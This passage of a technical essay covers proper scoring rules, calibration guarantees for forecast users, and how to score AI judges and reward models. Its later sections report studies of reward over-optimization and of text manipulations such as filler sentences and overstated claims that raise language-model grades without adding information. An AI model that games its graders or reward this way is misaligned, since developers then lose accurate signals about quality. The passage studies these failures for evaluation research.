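If action a has expected loss C(a), the expected score for reporting r is log r + C(a)/r, which is lowest at r = C(a). The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the expected loss honestly. The expected score is then log C(a) + 1, which is lowest for the action with the lowest expected loss.

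For the variance, the action is to name the mean and the loss is squared error. The lowest possible expected loss is the variance v, and the score becomes

log v + (m − y)²/v

Properization could not repair the score that divides squared error by the reported variance. Adding log v repairs it by penalizing exaggerated variance. For the coin toss between 0 and 10, the honest report of m = 5 and v = 25 has an expected score of 4.22. With the same mean, claiming a variance of 100 raises the expected score to 4.86, and claiming a variance of 1 raises it to 25.

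For expected shortfall beyond the α-quantile, the loss is

ℓ(a, y) = a + max(y − a, 0)/(1 − α)

Its expected value is lowest when a is the α-quantile, where it equals the expected shortfall. The logarithm requires the expected shortfall to be positive, but other versions of the score do not. In the stock example with α = 0.9, the lowest expected value is 2.30 + 10 × 0.1 = 3.30, which is the average demand in the busiest 10% of periods. It also equals the shop's lowest expected cost plus the mean demand.

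*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that joint scores can compare only pairs of estimates, each made up of a quantile and an expected shortfall. If one bank has the better estimate of expected shortfall and another has the better quantile, the joint score doesn't show which bank did better on expected shortfall. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) describes a two-stage alternative, in which the evaluator settles the quantile first and then treats expected shortfall as the mean of the losses beyond it. But if two banks report different quantiles, this method grades them on different sets of losses.

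Still, a pair of numbers lets us compare two sets of estimates directly. The traditional check in banking tests whether a bank's risk estimates are correct, so it can't rank two banks that both pass or both fail. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) proposes testing whether one set of estimates has a lower average joint score than another by more than chance would explain.

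The construction also applies to a system that answers a multiple-choice question and states its confidence. Confidence alone fails Osband's condition. A system that is certain of A and one that is certain of B both have a confidence of 100%, but an equal mixture of their beliefs has a confidence of 50%. Asking for the answer as well solves the problem if the score is right. Suppose a system gives A a 60% chance, B a 39% chance and C a 1% chance. If its only loss is the squared difference between its confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), it does best to answer C with a confidence of 1%. Its expected loss is then 0.01, against 0.24 for answering A with a confidence of 60%. Another version of Frongillo and Kash's score adds a loss of 1 for a wrong answer, which changes the expected losses to 1.00 for C and 0.64 for A. The system then does best to give its most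 likely answer and the probability it assigns to that answer.

### How many numbers are enough?

Frongillo and Kash define the elicitation complexity of a functional as the smallest number of reports that some score can elicit together and from which an evaluator can compute the functional. They also require the reports to be identifiable, because otherwise the digits of a single report could in principle encode an entire distribution. Reports are identifiable if some function of report and outcome averages to zero exactly when the reports are correct. For the mean, this function is x − y.

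A functional that is not elicitable may still need only one report. The square of the mean fails Osband's condition, since outcomes that are certain to be −1 and 1 both have a squared mean of 1, while their equal mixture has a squared mean of 0. But an evaluator can ask for the mean and square it. Other functionals need more reports:

| Functional | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| Square of the mean | 1 |
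| Variance | 2 |
| Expected shortfall | 2 |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at k levels | at most k + 1 |
| Entropy of a distribution over n outcomes | n − 1 |
| Mode of a continuous quantity | infinitely many |

Entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is, takes as many reports to elicit as the whole distribution. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) shows that no finite set of identifiable reports determines the mode. The midpoint of the most likely interval also needs infinitely many identifiable reports, even though a simple right-or-wrong score elicits it directly. Frongillo and Kash take this as a sign that the right-or-wrong score will be hard to use for training. Like a decision loss with only a few possible actions, that score usually stays the same when the forecast changes slightly.

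Scoring a report against more than one outcome can remove the need for additional reports. *Higher-order Gini indices* (2025) gives the variance as an example of a functional that becomes elicitable when the score can use two independent outcomes from the same distribution. Half the squared difference between the outcomes equals the variance on average, so the reported variance can be scored by its squared error from that quantity. This suits a laboratory test that someone can repeat, but not a forecast of tomorrow's demand, which has only one outcome.

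Asking for the right set of numbers guarantees the right answer only if the forecaster can report the truth. In *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, Hu and Kash (2025) study models too simple to report it. They score several reports separately, add the scores with different weights, and check how well the fitted model estimates the functional they want. In their simulations, the best estimate often came from giving one report no weight rather than weighting all reports equally.

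A Poisson model, which a shop might use for customer counts, shows how this can happen. Its variance always equals its mean. Suppose the true mean is 5 and the true variance is 10, so the mean of Y² is 35. The fitted model has a mean and variance of 5 if all the weight is on the mean, and 5.44 if all the weight is on Y². No other weighting gives a better variance estimate than 5.44, which is still far below 10 because the model can't have a larger variance without a larger mean.

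## What can a forecaster guarantee when its users' decisions are unknown?

A weather service can't ask every listener for a loss function, but it can still guarantee something to all of them if its forecasts are calibrated. In 1997 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that forecasts are calibrated if and only if no user who acts on them has any swap regret.

### Why calibration protects every user

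Swap regret is how much a user could have saved by replacing each action, wherever it was taken, with some other fixed action. For actions a₁, …, a_T and outcomes y₁, …, y_T, it is

max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [ℓ(aₜ, yₜ) − ℓ(σ(aₜ), yₜ)]

where σ assigns a replacement to each action.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who reports a 20% chance of rain on half the days and 80% on the other half. A user carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and loses 1 by getting wet or by carrying the umbrella on a dry day. If the forecasts are calibrated, the user's average loss is 0.2. Leaving the umbrella at home on the 80% days, or carrying it on the 20% days, would raise the loss on those days to 0.8, so the swap regret is zero.

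Now suppose it rains on 60% of the days with a 20% forecast. The user's average loss on those days is 0.6, and carrying the umbrella would have cut it to 0.4. Those days make up half of all days, so the swap regret is half of 0.2, or 0.1.

If forecasts are calibrated, the event happens with frequency x on the days when the forecast is x. The action that is best for a probability of x therefore has the lowest average loss on those days, so a user who takes it has no swap regret. Conversely, any miscalibration gives some user swap regret. Suppose the event happens with a different frequency q on those days, and a user's action is to name a number, with squared error as the loss. The user names x, but naming q instead would have lowered the average loss on those days by (x − q)².

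Real forecasts are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much they could lose by trusting the forecasts. That amount depends on what we compare their loss with.

### Comparison with a fixed action

The weakest reasonable promise is that a user who follows the forecasts will do no worse than one who ignores them and always takes the same action. A good score doesn't ensure even this. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time, when half of the events happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which is better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Suppose a user loses 0.9 from a miss and 0.1 from a false alarm, and so protects against any event whose forecast probability is above 10%. Following the forecasts gives this user a miss in 10% of cases and a false alarm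 in another 10%, for an average loss of 0.10, but always protecting would have given an average loss of only 0.05. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper score has a similar weakness.

The U-calibration error is the largest amount by which any user's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed action in hindsight, across all decision problems with bounded losses. If losses lie between 0 and 1, it is at most twice the ordinary calibration error, which is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. A forecaster whose forecasts are well calibrated can therefore guarantee every such user an average loss not much higher than that of the best fixed action.

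Miscalibrated forecasts can also guarantee that no user does worse than with a fixed action. Suppose a forecaster gives a 75% chance to events that always happen and a 25% chance to events that never do, and the two kinds are equally common. These forecasts meet the guarantee, so their U-calibration error is zero. But a user who protects against the event whenever its forecast probability is above 20% would protect every time. Reading "25%" as "never" would reduce that user's average loss by 0.1.

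### Calibration decision loss

In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) judge forecasters by swap regret, a stricter standard. Their calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret any user could have in a decision problem with losses between 0 and 1 and any number of actions.

Swap regret depends on how many actions a user can choose from. The user with a threshold of 20% protects on all days, so a swap would change the action on every day or on none, and this user's swap regret is zero. A user who buys a little protection at 25% and more at 75% could change one action without the other. Hu and Wu show that, because the maximum includes such users, the calibration decision loss equals the most that any user could save by replacing each forecast with the frequency observed after it.

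This loss can differ greatly from the ordinary calibration error. If a forecaster says 40% when the frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%, the calibration error is 0.2. The umbrella carrier loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of their 50% threshold as the frequency. But a user with a threshold of 39% protects on the 40% days and loses an expected 0.19 on each.

In general, the calibration decision loss lies between the square of the calibration error and twice the calibration error. The loss is relatively large when all the errors mislead the same user. For example, if a forecaster says 99% before events that always happen, a user with a threshold of 99.5% is wrong every time. The loss is much smaller when the errors are spread over many forecast values, because few errors are then near any one user's threshold.

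For yes-or-no events, an evaluator can estimate the worst case by checking only users who choose between two actions. If all users' losses are scaled to the same range, the worst result among these users estimates both the U-calibration error and the calibration decision loss to within a factor of two.

### How quickly the errors shrink

Researchers usually study these guarantees as a game against an adversary. Each day the forecaster announces a probability while the adversary, who knows the forecaster's method, chooses the outcome. If the forecaster uses no randomness, the adversary can keep the calibration error at 0.5 or more by making the event happen whenever the forecast is 50% or less and preventing it otherwise. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can drive the error toward zero by drawing forecasts at random, because the adversary then knows only how likely each forecast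 is when choosing the outcome.

The table gives the average error per forecast after T forecasts, leaving out constant factors.

| Error | Best known guarantee | Limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration error | T^(−0.337) | T^(−0.456) |
| Calibration decision loss | (log T)/√T | 1/√T |
| U-calibration error | 1/√T | 1/√T |

Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many forecasts if the error shrinks as 1/√T, and about 930 times as many if it shrinks as T^(−0.337).

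Ordinary calibration error shrinks more slowly because it counts every error, including those that don't affect a given user. Suppose a forecaster makes 10,000 forecasts, using each of 100 evenly spaced probabilities 100 times. Standard methods keep each observed frequency within about 1/√100, or 0.1, of the forecast. If every gap is that large, the calibration error is 0.1. But a user with a threshold of 50% can be misled only by forecasts between 40% and 60%, about a fifth of the total. The loss from a misleading forecast is the distance from the threshold to the observed frequency, which averages about 0.05. This user therefore loses at most about 0.01 per forecast, or 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Hu and Wu extend this argument to all bounded decisions and give an efficient method that achieves the rate in the table.

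The forecaster could lower the ordinary calibration error by using fewer distinct probabilities. Each one would then have more outcomes, but the forecasts would be rounded more coarsely. The best compromise uses about T^(1/3) probabilities, and the error then shrinks at Foster and Vohra's rate of T^(−1/3).

Foster and Vohra's rate stood for more than two decades. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gave the first proof that ordinary calibration can't reach 1/√T. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan and colleagues, 2024) strengthened that limit to the one in the table and improved on Foster and Vohra's rate by an unspecified amount. (The title refers to the total error, which is T times the average.) *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first improved rate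 with an explicit exponent. Its proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but not how to compute the forecasts efficiently. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gives an efficient method, again with an unspecified improvement.

A forecaster can guarantee these rates without assuming anything about how outcomes arise. Errors may shrink faster in practice, because outcomes such as weather and disease aren't chosen to make the forecasts wrong.

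### Protecting a named class of users

Full calibration is much harder to achieve with more than two outcomes. A model that gives probabilities for seven skin conditions may never report the same seven numbers twice, and the data needed to check its calibration can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. Calibrating each condition separately is easier, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that such forecasts can still have a large U-calibration error.

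*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) limits the guarantee to a specified class of users. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a class if the average loss that users calculate from the forecasts equals the average loss they actually incur. This must hold for every loss function in the class, combined with every decision rule that is best for some member of the class. Users then know that no other rule in the class would have served them better and that their average losses will match what they expected. The second assurance is useful to a hospital that can't follow up all its patients and may never learn its true losses.

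The main result concerns all users who choose among at most K actions. Each decision rule groups cases by recommended action, and the average forecast in each group must match the observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster says 10% and 30% equally often, and the event happens 20% of the time after either forecast. A user who protects only when the forecast is at least 50% never protects, so all cases fall into one group, and its average forecast of 20% is correct. A user with a threshold of 15% protects after a forecast of 30% but wrongly fails to protect after a forecast of 10%. The forecasts are therefore good enough for a class containing only the first user, but not for a class containing both.

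Zhao and colleagues' method repairs a model by searching for the grouping with the largest mismatch, shifting the forecasts in each group by the group's average error, and repeating. The data required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes, and apart from sampling error the repair doesn't worsen the squared error. The search is the difficult part, and *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for users with two actions. Zhao and colleagues use an approximate search with soft boundaries between groups.

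The method was tested on a collection of skin-lesion images. In one example, a hospital that trusted the original model when choosing whether to treat patients would have incurred much larger losses than it expected. The method almost closed this gap between expected and actual losses. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions, it narrowed the gap more than an existing recalibration method did, but it reduced actual losses only slightly. The main benefit was therefore a more reliable estimate of the loss rather than better treatment decisions. The method also helped on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, but by less.

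These guarantees also assume that losses are linear in the outcome. This always holds when the outcome is one of several categories, but it may not when the outcome consists of several measured quantities. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang and Wu, 2025) covers nonlinear losses for users who respond smoothly, meaning they take better actions more often than worse ones instead of always taking the best one.

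### How binning can mislead

Developers usually estimate calibration error by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing each bin's average forecast with the observed frequency. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, describe a case in which the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of bins. Suppose half of the events always happen and get a forecast of 51%, and the other half never happen and get 49%. With ten equal bins, the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and the estimated error is 0.49. With eleven, both fall in the middle bin, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the estimated error is zero.

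The calibration error of these forecasts is 0.49, or zero with eleven bins, and either number can mislead a user. A user whose threshold for protecting is 50% makes no mistakes, despite the error of 0.49. A user whose threshold is 40% protects every time and has an average loss of 0.2, even though the error with eleven bins is zero. That user could have avoided the whole loss by reading "49%" as "never".

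### Testing the guarantee on past forecasts

Calibration decision loss doesn't depend on bins, but an evaluator can't estimate it reliably from a sample. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Suppose a user reports each forecast and is scored by squared error. Because all the forecasts in a sample are different, the user could, in hindsight, have replaced each one with the outcome that followed it and had zero loss. The swap regret in the sample is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true swap regret is zero. So no measure can both limit the swap regret of users who take forecasts at face value and approach zero on samples from every calibrated forecaster.

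One way out is to consider only swaps that preserve the order of the forecasts. The "cutoff calibration error" does this, but it can miss the harm from a forecaster who ranks cases wrongly. Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask users to round forecasts before acting on them. Their soft-binned calibration decision loss works in three steps:

1. It rounds each forecast at random to a neighboring multiple of 1/m, with odds that keep the average unchanged.
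2. It approximates the decision loss of the rounded forecasts, ignoring gaps small enough to come from the rounding.
3. It picks the m, among powers of two, that best balances this loss against 1/m.

A user who rounds in the same way has a swap regret of at most four times this measure. The error in estimating the measure from T forecasts shrinks at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, which is provably the best possible rate for any measure with such a guarantee. Ordinary binning also gives a valid guarantee if users round to the bins, but its estimation error shrinks at a rate of only T^(−1/3), even with the best number of bins.

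The experiments, all on simulated data, are less decisive. The new measure had the smallest standard deviation in three of four settings, but its values were often smaller as well. In one setting it was 0.036 with a standard deviation of 0.006, against 0.117 and 0.015 for ten-bin error, so it was less precise relative to its size. The researchers also compared the measures with the swap regret of a user who had a threshold of 35% and did not round. For an ordinary model, the new measure, the cutoff error and the ten-bin error all tracked this regret closely. When the model's predictions were reversed, the ten-bin error still tracked it closely, but the new measure did so only moderately well and the cutoff error no longer did. Simple binning therefore worked at least as well for this user, and the reason to prefer the new measure is its guarantee for all users.

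Rounding also loses information. A user who rounds both 49% and 51% to 50% has no swap regret, but can no longer tell the events that always happen from those that never do.

### Trustworthy forecasts can be uninformative

In the town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, the forecaster who says 30% every day has no calibration error, no U-calibration error and no calibration decision loss. A user whose threshold for buying protection is 20% can't gain by treating "30%" as a different probability, but would lose less with the informative forecaster. A company that sells protection might prefer the constant forecast, because it leads this user to buy protection every day.

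Zhao and colleagues warn that a constant forecast can satisfy these guarantees, as do Gopalan and Hu, and both groups recommend also measuring accuracy. The guarantees also hold only on average over all cases, so a disease model can be calibrated for patients as a whole but badly wrong for a small group with an unusual medical history.

Omniprediction, which dates from 2022, also requires forecasts to be useful. A single forecaster must let each user do about as well as the best rule in a benchmark collection, for any loss function in a large family. The rules can use facts about the case, such as "treat if the lesion has grown". A constant forecast leads each user to take the same action every time, so it fails if such a rule would give some user a lower loss. But it can still pass if none of the benchmark's rules uses the facts that predict the outcome. Developers can achieve omniprediction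 through multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall.

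## How should an AI judge's verdicts be scored?

A developer who uses one AI system to grade the outputs of others usually knows what the grades are for, whereas a weather service doesn't know what its listeners will decide. This AI judge is typically a language model that gives a yes or no, a number, a preference between two answers or a written review. Developers use these verdicts to block outputs, send cases to a person, pick the best of several answers, rank systems and train new models. They usually test the judge by how often it agrees with people or with known answers, but an error that is harmless in one of these uses can do a lot of damage in another.

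### Blocking outputs and sending cases to a person

Suppose an AI judge screens 100 outputs, 10 of them harmful, and a person reviews whatever it flags. Each harmful output the judge misses adds 50 to the loss, and each harmless output it flags adds 1.

| Judge | Harmful outputs missed | Needless reviews | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 10 | 0 | 90% | 500 |
| Flags 20, including all the harmful ones | 0 | 10 | 90% | 10 |
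| Flags 8, all harmful | 2 | 0 | 98% | 100 |

The first two judges are equally accurate, but one causes 50 times as much loss as the other. The third is the most accurate but causes ten times as much loss as the second. For blocking, an evaluator should therefore weight each error by the loss it causes, which gives the judge's decision loss. If the judge reports a probability of harm p, flagging is worthwhile when 50p > 1 − p, so the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A judge that flags only outputs it considers more likely harmful than not uses a threshold of 50%.

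Now suppose the reviewers have time for only 10 cases. The second judge's 20 flags don't show which cases to read first. If the reviewers chose 10 at random, they would catch five harmful outputs on average, and the expected loss would rise from 10 to 255. When the number of reviews is fixed, the evaluator should measure how much harm is in the 10 cases the judge ranks highest.

### Picking an answer and ranking systems

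Developers often generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one the judge prefers. A judge used this way should be scored by the quality of the answer it picks. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) uses four answers with qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 to make a related point. Suppose one judge swaps the first two and orders everything else correctly. It agrees with the true order on five of the six pairs but picks an answer with a quality of 0.70. Another judge puts the best answer first and reverses the other three, so it agrees on only three pairs but picks the answer with a quality of 0.90. A random choice would average 0.74, so the first judge does worse than chance despite its higher pairwise agreement.

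Landesberg tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. GPT-5 rated four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, which many developers would accept. But choosing the top-rated answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because some prompts get good answers from every system and others get poor ones. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct ratings, so two thirds of the pairs were ties.

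Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly, instead of rating each separately, cut ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The 21% and 61% figures are both inflated by 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer. In a stricter test with four answers and a limited budget, comparing every pair did worse than separate ratings.

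Easy cases can make a judge look much better than it is. Including the deliberately bad answers in the test raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although its ability to separate similar answers had not changed. Recalibrating the ratings can mislead in the same way. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the quality of the choices almost unchanged, because it never reversed the order of two answers. The main evidence is limited because the reference ratings are only stand-ins for quality and the four answers came from different systems or settings. A test with several answers from one model, which is closer to normal use, covered only 24 prompts. In that test, the correlation was 0.70, but the judge achieved just 2% of the possible improvement.

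A developer could also pay for a better opinion on some of the prompts. Landesberg found that a narrow gap between the judge's top two ratings poorly predicted which prompts needed one, which makes sense because a second opinion is worth little when the two answers are equally good. It worked better to choose the prompts on which repeated judgments disagreed most, but this captured only about a quarter of the possible benefit.

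Ranking whole systems is easier in one respect, because random errors average out. Suppose system X deserves an average rating of 7.0 and system Y 6.8. If a judge's ratings are typically off by 2 points at random, it will still put X first about 99% of the time after 1,000 prompts. But if the judge adds 0.3 points for bulleted lists and only Y uses them, Y will average 7.1, and more prompts won't correct the order. An evaluator can check for this by counting how many pairs of systems the judge puts in the same order as people do. This measure suits ranking because every misplaced pair is an error in the result, whereas selection depends only on which option comes first.

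### Does a reward model's accuracy predict the results?

A reward model is a judge that scores a language model's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Benchmarks usually measure a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it scores the better answer higher.

Researchers have doubted this measure for several years. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) showed that optimizing harder against a reward model eventually lowers true quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reported a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the trained model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found little or no link for two methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

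Newer experiments show that the best way to score a judge depends on how it is used. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in which a reward model usually has to find the one good answer among four. To test selection, they had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven other tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

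To test how well the benchmark predicts training results, they used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Here the benchmark identified only the weakest reward models. Those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the top scorers produced much worse ones, because those reward models were built on a different base model from the language model's or had been trained on different prompts.

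Selection depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores among the answers that the language model is likely to write. Cutting this variance to a thousandth therefore multiplies the minimum time by ten. Training with a reward model that orders every pair of answers correctly can even be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second can succeed if it clearly rewards one very good answer, like the judge that picked the answer worth 0.90.

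The proof of this comparison assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for each answer, but experiments with real models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Because the variance depends on which answers the language model is likely to give, a reward model that works well for training one language model may train another slowly. A benchmark can't detect this if it doesn't account for the language model being trained.

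*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. On one, they scored 74.1% and 74.7%, but RRM-32B gave a wrong reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A model trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward continued to rise.

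Across seven reward models, the correlation between accuracy and the quality of the trained model was only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter measure, which also requires the judge to give the right reason, had correlations of 0.92 to 0.96. But this difference depends heavily on the one run that collapsed. Without it, the published averages for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Predicting such a collapse would be useful to a developer, but a single case is weak evidence that the stricter measure can do it. The stricter measure also relied on Gemini 3 Pro both to prepare the reference reasons and to decide whether the judges' reasons matched them.

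The seven reward models in this comparison differed by less than four percentage points on one benchmark, and a correlation is usually lower over a narrow range. That may partly explain why the correlation here was lower than the 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found with 113 reward models.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognize the answer that suits a particular user. Its conclusion describes the link between benchmark scores and later results as strong, but the rank correlations were only 0.26 for picking the best of 16 answers and 0.37 for PPO training. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few models, correlations of this size often arise by chance.

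Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, as *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model on math problems, changing only the source of the reward. Their calibrated judge, which did not see the answer key, gave the probability that each answer was correct. Training with its rewards raised accuracy on 500 test problems from 72.2% to 76.8%. Rewards from the answer key raised it to 76.9%, and random rewards to 72.9%.

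The calibrated judge had a Brier score of 0.077 on the answers written during training. A second judge, built on the same underlying model but read through its next-word probabilities, scored 0.106. Agnihotri and Kapoor list the hypothesis that better probabilities also trained a better model as only partly supported. They work for the company that built the calibrated judge.

The results were weaker on problems that the model mostly failed. On those problems, the judge gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. Training with the judge reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, a difference within the margin of error. The answer key also has a weakness on such problems. If all eight attempts are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This is an extreme case of the low variance that Razin and colleagues describe, and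 it occurs even though the answer key makes no mistakes.

### Scoring a written judgment

A written review makes many claims at once, often without probabilities. In 2024 Wu and Hartline proposed converting such a text into answers that a proper rule can score. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, apply the method to students' reviews of each other's homework, with an instructor's reviews as the truth:

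1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of one assignment and extracts the questions they answer, such as whether a proof has an error in its first step.
2. It reads off the instructor's answer to each question for each submission. The share of submissions with the answer "yes" is the question's base rate.
3. It reads off the student's answers in the same way. If the review doesn't address a question, the student's answer is taken to be the base rate.
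4. A proper rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's and combines the results.

One of the rules they consider is V-shaped, because the score an honest reviewer can expect forms a V with its lowest point at the base rate. Suppose a quarter of submissions have an error in the first step. Written as losses, the rule is:

| Student's review | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an error | 0 | 2/3 |
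| Reports no error | 1 | 1/3 |
| Doesn't mention it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A student who hasn't read the homework has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever they report. For example, reporting no error gives 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. A student who checks the homework and reports honestly has an expected loss of 1/4. If reviews were scored on accuracy alone, a student could write "no error" every time and be right on 75% of submissions.

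Many proper rules have this property, but the scores from some of them poorly match instructors' judgments of which reviews are good. Lu and colleagues therefore search for the proper rule whose scores are closest to a set of reference grades. They tested the resulting rule on 516 student reviews from 22 assignments in two algorithms courses. Its scores correlated at 0.72 with the instructors' grades, compared with 0.29 for an average of V-shaped rules and 0.55 for a language model that graded the reviews directly. The rule had an advantage because Lu and colleagues fitted it to those same grades, with up to six adjustable numbers per question and only about 23 reviews per assignment.

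These figures measure agreement with instructors. The case for honesty rests on a proof, which makes several assumptions:

- **The instructor's side.** The language model must read the instructor's answers correctly.
- **The student's side.** It must misread a student's answer less than half the time, whatever the review's wording. Suppose a student knows there is an error and says so, but the model reads the opposite with probability e. The expected loss is e, while writing the opposite would cost 1 − e and silence would cost 1/2. Honesty is best only if e is below one half.
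- **What students know.** Each student either knows the answer to a question or knows only the base rate. Someone who is 60% sure doesn't fit the scheme.

Honesty is still a student's best strategy even if the model extracts the wrong questions. But poor questions make the score less useful, and a student gains nothing by reporting a real flaw that no instructor's review addresses. If students' reviews are often misread, honesty may not always be the best strategy, but a student who knows nothing about the homework still can't expect a better score than they would get by admitting it.

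### Gaming a model grader

Most developers instead ask a language model to grade a text against a reference. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a writer can raise such a grade without adding information. They used seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. Their manipulations included rephrasing a text, adding filler sentences, hedging claims, and making claims more extreme. A grader failed a test if the manipulation raised the average grade by more than chance would explain.

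The four language models used as graders each failed between 18 and 26 of the 30 tests. Adding filler sentences raised the grades each model gave on at least one set of peer reviews. Making claims stronger often raised grades too, which would reward a system for overstating its confidence. Yet these graders agreed with human ratings better than nearly all the alternatives, so a developer who checked only that agreement would have chosen them.

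The graders also rewarded some texts that contained less information. In one test, another model wrote fluent answers to medical questions from the questions alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded these answers higher than the original answers by 1.18 standard deviations on average.

Xu and colleagues propose a different kind of measure, which splits a reference into single statements and asks a language model whether the text being scored supports each one. It then does the same with a reference for an unrelated task and subtracts the second result from the first. Filler and generic praise gain little, because they support both references about equally. Despite the paper's title, the measure is not a proper scoring rule, because it compares texts and involves no probability forecast.

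| Method | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) | Information-loss tests failed (of 37) | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement comparison | 0 | 3 | 0.20 to 0.47 |
| Whole-text comparison | 0 | 15 | 0.04 to 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader | 20 | 5 | 0.32 to 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini as grader | 19 | 5 | 0.26 to 0.63 |

In the information-loss tests, a method failed if the average grade did not clearly fall after the researchers removed or corrupted content. Both kinds of test are necessary because a noisy or insensitive measure can easily pass the manipulation tests, which require only that grades show no clear increase. The whole-text version resisted every manipulation but often failed to detect missing information. Noise or insensitivity is less likely to explain the statement version's resistance, since that version failed only three of 37 tests. The choice of language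 model doesn't explain it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted manipulation inside the statement comparison but failed 20 tests as an ordinary grader.

The theory behind the measure is about mutual information, which is how much we can learn about one text from another. Rewriting a text without learning anything new about the task can't increase the mutual information between the text and the reference. If the measure estimates this quantity to within ε, both for the original texts and for every manipulation of them, manipulation can raise the average grade by at most 2ε. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, this is a strong condition, because manipulated texts may be unlike anything the language model judges well. Their tests also used a fixed list of manipulations, while a system in training could try thousands of others and keep whichever raise its grade.

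## When should an evaluation use the decision's own loss?

An evaluator who knows which decision a system's output will feed has a strong reason to score the system by that decision's loss, because it measures the consequences users bear. For example, a developer who knows that missing a harmful output is 50 times as bad as a needless review can score AI judges by that loss, and the most accurate judge may have a higher loss than a less accurate one. A general proper score, such as the Brier score, is easier to defend when the losses from each error are unknown, disputed or changing. It can also serve a public benchmark whose users face different losses from the same errors, and it usually needs far less data to tell two systems apart.

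### What most evaluations measure instead

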